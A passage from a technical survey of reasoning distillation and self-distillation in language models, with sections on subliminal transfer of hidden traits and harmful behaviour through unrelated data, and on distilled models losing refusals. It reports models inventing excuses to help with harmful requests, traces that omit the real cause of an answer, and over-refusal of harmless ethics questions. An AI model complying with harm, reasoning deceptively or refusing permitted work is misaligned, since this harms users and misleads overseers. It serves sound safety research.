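Later experiments on small models have not overturned this conclusion, but they mostly test what reinforcement learning adds to a model that can already reason. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) applied GRPO to DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student, and its AIME 2024 score rose from 54.7% to 56.0%. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. GRPO raised the models' averages on three mathematics contests by 0.6 to 2.2 points, while supervised fine-tuning on OpenThoughts solutions lowered them by 1.3 to 2.6 points.

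So for a model that already reasons at length, further distillation can be worse than reinforcement learning. Kajitsuka and colleagues found a similar drop when they distilled into well-tuned models. These runs differ from DeepSeek's test, which began with a base model and lasted far longer. Zhao, Xie and colleagues also cite several reports, including the one on Qwen3, in which distillation from a stronger model produced higher scores than reinforcement learning and took less compute.

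### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation keeps the student's own attempts but replaces the single reward with feedback at every token. The student writes a response ŷ to a question x. The teacher then reads the response and, at each position, gives its full distribution over the next token. The loss is the average distance between the two models' distributions:

> L = E_{ŷ ~ p_S(· | x)} [ (1 / |ŷ|) Σ_n D( p_T(· | x, ŷ_<n) ‖ p_S(· | x, ŷ_<n) ) ]

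D can be the KL divergence in either direction or the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The teacher doesn't generate any text, so it needs only one forward pass over the finished text.

In the formula above, ŷ_<n is the student's own text, so training covers the mistakes the student makes. Off-policy training never shows the student how to continue after them. Suppose the student writes "12 × 6 = 62". Just before the 62, a good teacher puts nearly all its probability on 72. After the 62, the teacher's distribution can show how to recover, for instance by checking the multiplication. The student gets this feedback whether or not it reaches the correct answer, 52.

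A cheaper version looks only at the token that the student picked and treats the difference in log probability as an advantage:

> A_n = ln p_T(ŷ_n | x, ŷ_<n) − ln p_S(ŷ_n | x, ŷ_<n)

If the student gave the token "62" a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gave it 0.001, A_n is −5.7, and training makes that token less likely. Reinforcement learning would have used a single value for all the tokens in the response.

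*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023), by Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, tested the method on GSM8K with two copies of FLAN T5-Large, an early Google model. The teacher had trained on GSM8K and scored 20.5%, while the student started at 14.4%. Students that learned from the teacher outscored it, and those that trained on text they had generated themselves scored highest.

The method needs the teacher's probabilities, so a commercial model that returns only text can't serve as the teacher. The usual form of the method also requires both models to divide text into the same tokens. Some of the mismatch also moves to the teacher, which must predict what comes after mistakes it would rarely make itself.

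### The same model as teacher

Zhao, Xie and colleagues don't use a larger model. Their on-policy self-distillation has the same basic setup as Kalwar and colleagues' experiments with hidden traces, and the teacher's prompt includes a reference solution y*. The loss is the one above, with p_T(· | x, y*, ŷ_<n) as the teacher's distribution. The teacher's prompt presents the solution and asks the model to make a new attempt in its own way. The program then scores the student's response as if it were that attempt. The assumption is that a model can follow a solution that it could not have found.

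The student models trained on up to 30,000 OpenThoughts problems, with one response of at most 1,024 tokens per problem. GRPO used eight responses of up to 16,000 tokens each. The scores are average percentages on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, a contest run by Harvard and MIT students.

| Qwen3 model | Before | Fine-tuning | GRPO, best | Self-distillation, step 100 | Self-distillation, best |
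|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 37.1 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 42.5 | 43.4 |
| 4 billion | 61.2 | 58.6 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 63.6 |
| 8 billion | 61.8 | 59.8 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 64.8 |

The "best" columns report the highest test scores reached during training, and choosing the peak on the tests themselves inflates the results for both methods. At the fixed stopping point of 100 steps, self-distillation was well ahead for the smallest model, but the 4-billion-parameter model had gained only 0.2 points. The evidence that self-distillation saves computation is stronger. For the smallest model, more than half of GRPO's batches soon had identical rewards within every group and so gave no training signal, while self-distillation still had a target at every token.

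The gains also depended on how the loss was computed. The teacher and student disagreed much more about connecting words than about numbers and operators, so Zhao, Xie and colleagues capped how much any one vocabulary entry could add to the loss at a given position. Without this cap, accuracy collapsed. On AIME 2025, the smallest model rose from 36.7% to 41.1% after 100 steps with KL(p_T ‖ p_S), but fell to 35.0% with KL(p_S ‖ p_T). Matching the full distribution worked better than scoring only the sampled tokens, but took more memory.

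### How seeing the solution can do harm

A model writes shorter responses with fewer expressions of uncertainty when it is given the solution. Kim, Luo and colleagues tested DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student model on 100 problems that it had solved in one to four of eight attempts. Without the solution, its responses averaged 13,054 tokens and 182.5 words of uncertainty, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check". When the prompt included a full solution with the original reasoning, the model scored 98%, and its responses averaged 1,873 tokens and 8.8 such words.

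They then fine-tuned the same model on 800 correct responses of one kind or the other. The table gives percentages of correct answers.

| Training responses | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 37.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| Written without the solution | 51.0 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
| Written with the solution | 20.2 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

Although all the training answers were correct, training on the second set cut the model's AIME score by more than half. Kim, Luo and colleagues explain that the model learned a confident style that makes sense only with the solution at hand. The two sets also differ about sixfold in length, so this experiment can't show whether the missing words or the missing steps lowered the score.

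On-policy training did not prevent the problem. The researchers used SDPO, which is closely related to Zhao, Xie and colleagues' method. When the teacher had full solutions in its context, the student lost about 40% of its AIME 2024 score and about 15% of its AMC 2023 score. To investigate the cause, they ran GRPO with a penalty on ten words that express uncertainty. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than under SDPO. Li, Cao and colleagues had seen little harm from removing sentences with such words from training traces, but their traces kept the rest of the exploration, whereas a model that has the solution never explores.

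SDPO had earlier beaten GRPO in chemistry and programming. Kim, Luo and colleagues point out that the chemistry data contained only six main types of question and the programming experiment used the same 131 problems for training and testing. Their own mathematics data had 14,000 problems, and they tested on new ones. When they trained on 128 problems or fewer, SDPO quickly reached high training scores with responses up to eight times shorter. But its scores on AIME 2024 and MATH-500 fell most when the training set was smallest. Success on a narrow set of familiar tasks is therefore weak evidence that the student reasons better.

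Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, isolated the role of the solution. Self-distillation lowered the contest averages of all five reasoning models they trained on OpenThoughts problems, by 0.8 to 6.4 points. For Qwen3-1.7B, they also tried a larger teacher from the same family, with 8 billion parameters:

| Teacher | Solution in its prompt | Student's average |
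|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 37.2 |
| 8 billion parameters | No | 39.2 |
| 8 billion parameters | Yes | 35.0 |
| The student's own starting version | Yes | 30.8 |

Training with the same large teacher helped when the teacher didn't have the solution but hurt when it did. All three runs limited training responses to 4,096 tokens, so the short limit alone can't explain the loss. The loss appeared mainly when the trained models were allowed long answers. With 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per answer, they matched or beat their starting versions. With 32,000 or more, they matched those versions at best, because they stopped earlier and used less of the extra space.

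The token-level advantage suggests how this happens. Suppose the student has written "12 × 6 = 72" and gives "Wait" a probability of 0.2 as the next token. A teacher without the solution might give it 0.3, for an advantage of +0.4. A teacher with "12 × 6 = 72" in its prompt might give it 0.02, because the step needs little checking, for an advantage of −2.3. Kaur and colleagues found that the advantage changed sign in this way at real points of self-correction. They also counted "forks", positions where the teacher's most likely token has a probability below 0.25. In Qwen3-4B's reasoning, the median share of positions that were forks fell from about 8.3% to 3.5% when the teacher had the full solution. In an instruction-tuned model's responses, it stayed near 6%.

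This helps reconcile the results with those of Zhao, Xie and colleagues, whose student models generated their training responses with Qwen3's thinking mode off. When Kaur and colleagues did the same with the 4-billion-parameter model, they avoided the harm but saw no gain. The model's average score in tests with thinking on went from 59.1% to 59.0%, but it fell to 53.2% when thinking was also on during training. The claim that self-distillation suits instruction-tuned models better than reasoning models also rests on small differences. On number puzzles, two instruction-tuned models gained 0.6 points each, while one reasoning model lost 1.1 and another gained 1.6.

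Self-distillation can also lower a model's scores while making it express more doubt. In Arib, Akter and colleagues' *Teach Yourself Where to Look* (2026), it lowered Qwen3-4B's average on four contests from 46.8% to 42.4%, while the model's use of uncertainty words rose by 71%. Its training responses started out short, at about 1,100 tokens, and grew to 6,100. The 8-billion-parameter model gained 1.9 points under the same method. The effect may depend on how much uncertainty the model expressed before training.

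Students can even copy a teacher's references to text that they can't see. In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026), students wrote about "the given solution" when their prompt contained only the question. Three ways of presenting the solution to the teacher had all made it a better solver. But 3% of the tokens accounted for 52% of the disagreement between teacher and student, so a few habits of phrasing can have a large influence on training.

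### Repairs

The simplest fix is to give the teacher less information. In Kaur and colleagues' experiments, giving it only the final answer did less damage. Kim, Luo and colleagues also reduced the damage by removing the exploratory reasoning from the solution, but their student still ended below its starting score. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, proposes ranking the teacher's information by how far it presupposes the solution. By that ranking, a complete worked solution is among the riskiest choices, and feedback about an error is safer.

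Freezing the teacher at the student's starting parameters also helps. If the teacher follows the student during training, the student's growing confidence makes the teacher more confident too. Kim, Luo and colleagues found that even slow updates to the teacher led to shorter responses and lower scores.

*One Teacher, Many Views* (2026) addresses a different weakness: replacing one valid solution with another can change the teacher's distribution considerably. The method shows the teacher several partial versions v of the solution and averages the resulting distributions p_v into p̄. This average is the exact target for a student q that should be close to all the versions, because

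> E_v[KL(p_v ‖ q)] = constant − Σ_k p̄(k) ln q(k)

where k runs over the vocabulary, and the right-hand side is smallest when q = p̄. The averaged teacher consistently gave better results than a teacher with one full solution, in mathematics and science.

Another proposal, from *Diagnosing and Mitigating Thinking Collapse in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), blends the teacher's distribution with that of the frozen original model, which has no solution in its prompt. The original gets more weight where the teacher seems likely to suppress thinking. *Preference-Based Self-Distillation* (2026) adds a reward-based objective to distribution matching. Its Qwen3-4B student scored 77.3% on AIME 2024 with full reasoning in the teacher's prompt and 76.8% with only the answer, so this method hardly depends on the worked solution.

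Developers may be able to choose what information to give the teacher before doing a full training run. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared 16 kinds of information on three sets of tasks for AI agents. Checking whether the information changed the teacher's predictions specifically at the steps where the student went wrong was a better way to predict the student's gain than measuring how much the information helped the teacher, which was unreliable.

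Average accuracy can also hide a loss of diversity. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* finds that responses become more alike when the teacher's prompt contains a correct solution that the model sampled itself. The model does well on a single attempt, but further attempts add less than they should. This matters to anyone who plans to sample many solutions and pick the best, or to continue with GRPO, which needs attempts that differ in success.

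### Answering from part of the trace

Self-distillation can also withhold part of the reasoning instead of adding a solution. Silvestri and Cetin (2026), in *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation*, start with a frozen copy of a reasoning model, which writes a full trace r and an answer y. The program cuts the trace at a random point, anywhere from the beginning to the end, and the student has to give the same answer from the remaining part r̄:

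> L = KL( p_T(y | x, r) ‖ p_S(y | x, r̄) )

The loss covers only the answer's tokens. For the pens problem, the student might see "12 × 6 = 72." and have to answer 52 immediately, whereas in Li, Guo and colleagues' recovery test the student could first write out the missing steps. The student is trained to give the teacher's answer even when it is wrong, so the method needs no answer key.

In the tests, the student wrote its own trace until the program stopped it after a fixed number of tokens and required it to answer. Each pair of figures shows Qwen3-4B's accuracy in percent before and after training on questions from the same collection as the test. In Countdown, the task is to make a given number by combining others. Dolci is a harder mathematics collection.

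| Reasoning tokens allowed | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Countdown | Dolci |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 26.3 → 63.5 | 21.2 → 25.8 | 26.0 → 35.1 | 9.3 → 11.8 |
| 512 | 83.2 → 92.1 | 45.4 → 58.0 | 60.3 → 63.2 | 11.5 → 15.5 |
| 2,048 | 93.6 → 93.8 | 80.8 → 85.6 | 76.6 → 78.3 | 17.2 → 19.9 |
| 8,192 | 94.5 → 93.6 | 91.4 → 91.2 | 84.9 → 81.3 | 34.2 → 24.2 |

The gains are large where the budget is small and the problems are easy. Silvestri and Cetin describe the differences at the largest budgets as increasingly trivial and task-dependent, but the 10-point drop on Dolci is not trivial. The untrained model gained most there from its last few thousand tokens. Trained models also wrote shorter traces when nobody interrupted them, although the training loss has no length term. On hard problems, they may stop too soon.

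Some of the benefit carried over to other tasks. After training on GSM8K questions, the same model's score on MATH-500 rose from 45.4% to 58.8% with a budget of 512 tokens, but fell from 91.4% to 86.2% with 8,192. Its score on Dolci rose at every budget, reaching 39.3% with 8,192 tokens. Training on the easy GSM8K questions worked better for Dolci than training on Dolci itself, possibly because a truncated trace from an easy problem more often contains enough to determine the answer.

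## What else the student picks up from its teacher

Training on next-token loss pushes a student to match every regularity in the training text, including ones that nobody intended or would notice. The student can acquire odd preferences, stop refusing dangerous requests or start writing thousands of unnecessary tokens while its mathematics scores rise. Developers usually judge a student by its accuracy, so they can miss these changes.

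### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. A teacher with some trait writes data unrelated to the trait, a program filters out any reference to the trait, and a student fine-tuned on the remaining data still acquires it.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the standard experiment. They told a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that it loved wolves and had it continue sequences such as "378, 232, 489, 550". They kept 10,000 continuations that contained only numbers and separators, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on them. When asked about its favourite animal, the copy mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and in up to 50.4% afterwards. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect when the training data was code or reasoning traces instead of numbers, and when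 the teacher gave harmful answers instead of liking an animal.

Stricter filters don't solve the problem. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher that preferred dolphins only paraphrased existing text, and a filter checked that the paraphrases were faithful. Students still became 19.1 percentage points more likely to choose dolphins when the texts were unrelated to dolphins, and 18.1 points more likely when the texts contradicted the preference. The signal is also concentrated in a few tokens. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) compares the probabilities a model assigns to the same text with and without the trait. On average, five tokens account for about 70% of the difference in a sequence.

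### Why unrelated data can carry a trait

The original explanation depends on the teacher and student having the same starting parameters, θ. Suppose that acquiring the trait moved the teacher to θ + εΔ. If ε is small, the two models' outputs on an input x differ by about εJΔ, where J holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. If the student now takes a small gradient step of size η to reduce half the squared difference, its parameters change by

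> δ = η ε JᵀJΔ, and therefore δ · Δ = η ε ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

For any x, the step never points away from the change that gave the teacher its trait. A student with different parameters has a different J, so this guarantee doesn't apply to it. The inequality also doesn't determine how much of the trait the student acquires.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, looked for the change inside the models. A steering vector is a vector that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its internal activations h. They computed the teacher's vector by comparing its activations with and without the instruction to love an animal:

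> v = average over x of [ h(trait instruction, x) − h(neutral instruction, x) ]

Fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's activations in much the same direction. When the researchers removed v from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the preference hardly transferred. Undoing the shift in a trained student removed more than half of the preference. For four animals, adding the vector to an untrained model never changed its stated favourite, and those preferences did not transfer either.

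A single steering vector can't explain everything a student picks up from its teacher. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters, then fine-tuned a student on the teacher's answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, while the best steering vector they could find raised it to only 48.8%. In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. After training on the teacher's number sequences, the student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and on none with a man's name.

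### How general is the effect?

Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls passed between copies of the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) later found that preferences can sometimes pass between different models too. They trained many small models on number sequences. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of the students chose the teacher's animal more often than any control student did, and their median gain was 35.3 points. When the models differed in their starting parameters and in the order of their pretraining data, 19% of students beat every control, with a median gain of 0.8 points, though a few gained far more, up to 61.1 points.

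On-policy distillation depended less on the teacher and student starting from the same model. It passed on a preference for bears in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, even though the student wrote all the text itself. Most of the detailed experiments used models with 160 million parameters. The strongest transfers through numbers between different models often came after training long enough to damage the student's language ability.

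Nief and colleagues consider the effect an artifact of LoRA because it disappeared when they updated all the parameters. That conclusion is too strong, since Tang and colleagues and *Subliminal Steering* (2026) both report transfer with full fine-tuning. But the effect is fragile. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers mentioned them in 19.9% when the system prompt called it ChatGPT instead of Qwen, and in 12.9% when the system prompt was empty.

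Testing for a known trait can also miss the change. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that students pick up related preferences too, and that some of these often grow more than the teacher's own. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) propose a method that doesn't require knowing the trait. They train on several datasets from one teacher and look for a parameter change common to all of them. Removing that change suppressed animal preferences with almost no loss of task performance, though such preferences are much simpler than a tendency to deceive.

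### Harmful behaviour from worked solutions

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to reasoning distillation. The researchers created teachers by fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on harmful responses about medicine or sport. The teachers gave coherent but harmful answers to 83.3% of test questions in those fields, compared with 6.7% for the original model. Copies of the original model then learned from the teachers, using either general questions or MATH problems. The figures are the percentages of the students' answers that were harmful.

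| Training method | General questions | MATH problems |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | 57.6 | 25.6 |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2 | 24.5 |
| Matching the teacher's full probabilities on its answers | 71.5 | 31.8 |

Training on solutions to mathematics problems passed on much less of the harmful behaviour than training on general answers, but it still roughly quadrupled the original rate. The students' rate of harmful behaviour reached 21.8% even when the text was MATH's own reference solutions and the teacher supplied only probabilities. In on-policy runs with another model, discarding the student's harmful outputs before each update made no difference. The increase is measured against an untrained model, so some of it could in principle come from training itself. That seems unlikely, because training with an aligned teacher reduced harmful behaviour on every kind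 of data the researchers tried.

In self-distillation, the teacher and student start from exactly the same parameters, so the student can easily pick up any unwanted trait in the teacher copy. DeepSeek's students did not share R1's starting parameters, which should have made this kind of transfer weaker.

### Refusals after training on traces

Safety behaviour can change even when the teacher is harmless. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) tested reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and the models they came from, on 313 harmful requests. The original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the requests, and the reasoning models to between 60% and 95%. The researchers limited reasoning to 500 tokens and set a low cut-off for "harmful", 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, but they applied the same cut-off to both kinds of model.

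Training on the thousand science and puzzle traces in an updated s1 dataset was enough to cause the change. The resulting models' reasoning often included excuses for helping with harmful requests. Asked how to steal customers' credit card details, one model wrote that the user might be a security professional testing a shop's defences, though nothing in the request suggested this. Yong and Bach found no such excuses in the s1 traces. The models could still recognise harmful requests, classifying 95% to 99% of them as unsafe when asked. Models trained only by reinforcement learning behaved the same way, so imitating a teacher isn't the only cause.

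*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) is a broader audit that compares reasoning models with instruction-tuned ones. It separates "fine-tuning", which includes a student trained on the s1 data, from "distillation", which includes DeepSeek's students, but both groups learned from written traces.

| Measure, in percent | Instruction-tuned | Fine-tuned on traces | Distilled |
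|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score, neutral instructions | 17.7 | 41.9 | 20.3 |
| Stereotyped answers, neutral instructions | 4.9 | 4.5 | 10.5 |
| Refusals of harmless ethics questions | 0.5 | 82.7 | 32.0 |
| Private details leaked after examples of leaking | 96.5 | 88.2 | 49.7 |

On a set of adversarial prompts, the share of safe responses fell from 80% to 20% in the distilled models. But they also refused far more harmless ethics questions and leaked fewer private details, so they became less cautious in some ways and more cautious in others. Some of the differences may predate the training on traces, because DeepSeek's smallest student started from a mathematics model and the audit compares it with a general instruction-tuned model. Yong and Bach's comparison better isolates the effect of the traces, because it sets the 7-billion-parameter s1 student against the instruction-tuned Qwen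 model it came from.

### Restoring refusals

Adding as few as 50 traces that reason about safety raised that student's refusal rate on harmful requests above 95%, and Yong and Bach report that its reasoning performance held up. Other repairs have had worse side effects. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tests two of them, SafePath and STAR-1, on DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student. Both made it refuse every harmful request that was stated outright, but they were less reliable when the model had to piece the request together from fragments. Refusals of harmless prompts also rose from 1.6% to 41.2% with SafePath and 36.4% with STAR-1.

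Safety traces, like mathematical ones, seem to do less damage when they resemble the student's own writing. *ThinkSafe* (2026) has the student write its own refusals. Using another model's safety traces instead sometimes improved safety, but it worsened reasoning in every teacher-student pairing. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) similarly has the student rewrite an existing safety dataset before training on it. Short, templated refusals can also restore safety, but according to *Safety for Whom?* (2026) they can seriously weaken reasoning. A teacher's traces can still work if the developer prompts for them carefully. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports far fewer harmful answers from such traces, with reasoning largely unaffected and an acceptable rise in unnecessary refusals.

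### Long reasoning on easy questions

Students also learn to reason at length where it isn't needed. In *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained three students of at most a billion parameters each on solutions written by teachers. Like those of Lan and colleagues, these teachers mix the parameters of a reasoning model and a short-answer model. The training problems all came from MATH, and the short-answer model could also solve every one, so the long solutions were unnecessary. On the easy problems of GSM8K, students trained on long solutions wrote 3,596 tokens per question and got 34.2% right, while those trained on short solutions wrote 411 and got 48.5% right.

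The long training solutions averaged 2,100 to 3,100 tokens, but students trained on them wrote 2,800 to 7,000 tokens on MATH-500 problems and got stuck in loops in 14% to 80% of their responses. These problems are smaller in larger models. In Silvestri and Cetin's experiments, the 4-billion-parameter reasoning model Phi-4-mini-reasoning scored 87.7% on GSM8K with 1,024 reasoning tokens and 90.9% with 8,192. Compressing the traces before training reduces these problems but also lowers accuracy somewhat.

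Kim, Jung and colleagues then looked for the habit in the students' parameters. They trained with LoRA, which restricts the change ΔW in each weight matrix to a small number of directions, in this case 16. For each matrix, they collected the directions U_i from students whose teachers still wrote out their thinking, and kept those that the students largely shared:

> P = (1/n) Σ_i U_i U_iᵀ,  V = eigenvectors of P with eigenvalues above 0.5

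This left five to eight directions. To remove them from a student without retraining it, the researchers replaced ΔW with

> ΔW′ = (I − VVᵀ) ΔW

Hesitation words such as "wait" fell to 3% or 4% of their former frequency. On GSM8K, the edited students wrote 353 tokens per question and scored 47.6%, nearly matching students trained on short solutions.

The long reasoning can be removed, but other behaviour the student learned may be removed with it. The shared directions made up 47% to 72% of the training update by squared size. For two of the three pairs of teacher models, removing these directions mostly returned the student to its behaviour before training. For those two pairs, removing the largest components of the update worked almost as well, leaving 6% and 11% of the hesitation words. The edited students averaged 24.7% on MATH-500, slightly below the untrained students' 26.9%. Adding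 the directions to a short-answer student at double strength brought the hesitation back, but the student then rarely finished its answers. The experiment locates much of what these very small students learned, but only one pair of teachers provides any evidence that distinguishes thinking from length alone.

### Is the student's trace a reliable account?

The loss does not compare a trace with the student's own computation. If the teacher writes "let me check" before checking a sum, the student learns to write those words there but may not learn to check. Still, every token of the trace becomes input to the next step, so even copied words can influence the answer.

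Some experiments have directly measured the gap between trace and answer. Bhambri and colleagues' students mostly answered the bAbI questions correctly without quoting the right facts, so those answers can't have depended on the facts in the trace. In the maze experiment with a pretrained model, correct plans always followed a valid search on one type of maze but usually did not on another, so the reliability of a model's traces can vary with the type of problem.

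Yong and Bach also measured the s1 student's internal activations. At the last token of a harmful request, before any reasoning, they already pointed strongly towards complying, whereas those of the original Qwen model pointed towards refusing. The excuse that follows in the trace therefore leaves out an important cause of the answer, the effect of the earlier training. The excuse still influenced the answer, however. As the student wrote such sentences, its internal measure of the request's harmfulness fell, and when the researchers raised it again, refusals returned.

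Distillation may also transfer some of the teacher's way of using a trace, since Hartman and colleagues found that a distilled student attends more to the sentences its teacher attends to. But attention to a sentence doesn't show that the answer depends on it. These experiments also don't measure how often distilled students leave out something that affected their answers. Researchers could measure this by planting a misleading pattern in the prompt, as in the experiment where the right option was always "(A)", and counting how often the student mentions it before and after distillation.

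## Training on feature attributions and human highlights

Training on written solutions shapes what a student writes, but it doesn't control which parts of the input the answer depends on. If the negative reviews in a training set mostly say "film" and the positive ones say "movie", a classifier can get the labels right by looking for "film", and training on the labels alone won't correct this. Explanation regularisation adds a second training signal about which words should matter.

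### Penalising the wrong reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed that a person mark the parts of each input that should not matter, and that training penalise the network for being sensitive to them:

> L = − Σ_n ln p(y_n | x_n) + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d ( A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k ln p(k | x_n) )² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i²

Here A_nd is 1 if feature d of example n is irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and k runs over the possible labels. The first term is the cross-entropy loss, and the last penalizes large parameters.

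Ross and colleagues could instead have penalized small gradients on the relevant features. They decided against this because nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be, and because gradients should be small for inputs far from the boundary between two labels.

They used log probabilities because these worked best in practice. The case of two labels suggests a reason. If s is the model's score for "negative" and p = 1 / (1 + e^−s), then

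> ∂p/∂x = p(1 − p) · ∂s/∂x
>
> ∂[ln p + ln(1 − p)]/∂x = (1 − 2p) · ∂s/∂x

When p is 0.99, the first factor is about 0.01 and the second is −0.98. A penalty on the plain probability would therefore hardly affect a confident model, even one that was confident because of "film". A penalty on the summed version has no effect at p = 0.5, where the factor is zero.

Developers usually choose a setting such as λ₁ by trying several values on held-out data. That fails here if the held-out data contains the same misleading pattern, because the model scores best by exploiting it. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equal. In their tests, being off by a factor of ten made little difference.

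Their clearest result comes from a standard set of handwritten digits. They added a grey square to a random corner of each image. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A small network scored 99.6% in training but 55% in the test. When they penalised gradients on the square's pixels, test accuracy returned to about 96%, the same network's accuracy on the original images. In another experiment, two different rules could classify a set of small coloured images. Annotating 50 images, 0.2% of the data, was enough to switch the network from one rule to the other, as long as every training batch included annotated images. Both tests favour the method, because the experimenters had built the rules into the data and knew exactly which pixels to mark.

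### A worked example

Take the review "the film was dull", in which an annotator has highlighted only "dull". The other three words count as irrelevant. To keep the arithmetic simple, let x_i be 1 if word i is present, and let the score for "negative" be

> s = Σ_i w_i x_i

The gradient of s with respect to x_i is then the weight w_i. The table shows the penalty applied to these gradients, with λ₁ = 1 and a step size of 0.1.

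| | the | film | was | dull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (equal to the weight) | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Marked irrelevant, A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Contribution to the penalty | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Slope of the penalty, 2Aw | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Weight after one step | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

The penalty is 0.65 before weighting. It lowers the weight of "film" eight times as much as the weight of "the" and leaves the weight of "dull" unchanged. As a result, the score falls from 1.40 to 1.22, and the probability of the correct label falls from 0.80 to 0.77. The cross-entropy loss raises all four weights equally, since all four words are present, but the penalty keeps pulling three of them back towards zero. Over many steps, the score comes to depend on "dull" instead of "film".

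A network with a hidden layer has more ways to satisfy the penalty. If hidden unit j receives the input u_j = Σ_i w_ji x_i and applies a function φ to it, then

> s = Σ_j v_j φ(u_j), so the gradient for "film" is Σ_j v_j φ′(u_j) w_j,film

Training can shrink this gradient by lowering the weights w that lead from "film" to the hidden units. It can also lower the weights v that lead from those units to the score, or move u_j to a region where φ is flat. The last two changes also weaken the effect of every other word that passes through the same units, including "dull".

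### The cost of differentiating twice

Write g_i for the gradient of s with respect to input i, and R = Σ_i A_i g_i² for the penalty. To reduce R, training needs its slope with respect to every parameter θ:

> ∂R/∂θ = 2 Σ_i A_i g_i · ∂g_i/∂θ = 2 Σ_i A_i g_i · ∂²s / (∂θ ∂x_i)

Since g_i is already a derivative, this is the gradient of a gradient. In the linear example, the second derivative was 1 for each word's own weight, but in a deep network almost any parameter can influence any g_i. The program doesn't have to write out all these second derivatives, because R is a single number and one backward run gives its slope with respect to every parameter. However, that run has to go back through the computation of the gradients as well as the original forward run.

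The penalty roughly doubles the computation in each training step. An ordinary step takes about as much computation as three forward runs, because a full backward run takes about twice as much as a forward run. With the penalty, the program makes one forward run, computes the input gradients, which takes about as much computation again, and then differentiates through both, which takes about as much as four more forward runs. The total is about six. Memory use also rises, because the program must keep the intermediate values of the first backward run until the second one finishes.

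### Other targets and distances

Later methods mostly compare the model's attributions a with a target t, instead of only penalising irrelevant features. *ER-TEST* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) compared six measures of the distance between a and t, using human highlights as the target, so that t_i is 1 for a highlighted word and 0 otherwise. The mean absolute error, (1/n) Σ |a_i − t_i|, worked best for judging whether reviews were positive. No measure was consistently best for deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

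One alternative, the order loss, requires only that every highlighted word score higher than every other word:

> Σ over highlighted i of ( min( a_i / (highest score of any other word) − 1, 0 ) )²

In the example above, "dull" has a score of 0.5 and "film" has 0.8, so the loss is (0.5/0.8 − 1)², or about 0.14. The loss reaches zero once the two scores are equal. This makes training less sensitive to mistakes in the highlights, but it also means the loss does nothing to widen even a tiny lead for "dull".

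Word lists can supply targets with less work. A developer takes an existing list of words that express sentiment and treats every word on it as highlighted wherever it occurs. No one has to read the training examples, but "dull" is then highlighted even in "a dull green cover", where it isn't a criticism.

The target can also come from a teacher model. *AD-KD* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) trained a small BERT on the correct labels and on a larger BERT's probabilities and attributions. The attributions were based on integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over points on a straight line from a blank input to the real one, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two inputs. Averaging helps when the gradient at the real input is misleadingly small. But computing gradients at many points took too much computation, so *AD-KD* used only the real input. The method then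 reduces to multiplying the gradient by the difference between each word's embedding and a blank one, and the length of the resulting vector is the word's score.

Before comparing teacher and student, the program divides each list of scores by its overall length:

> ã = a / ‖a‖, L_attr = ‖ã_T − ã_S‖

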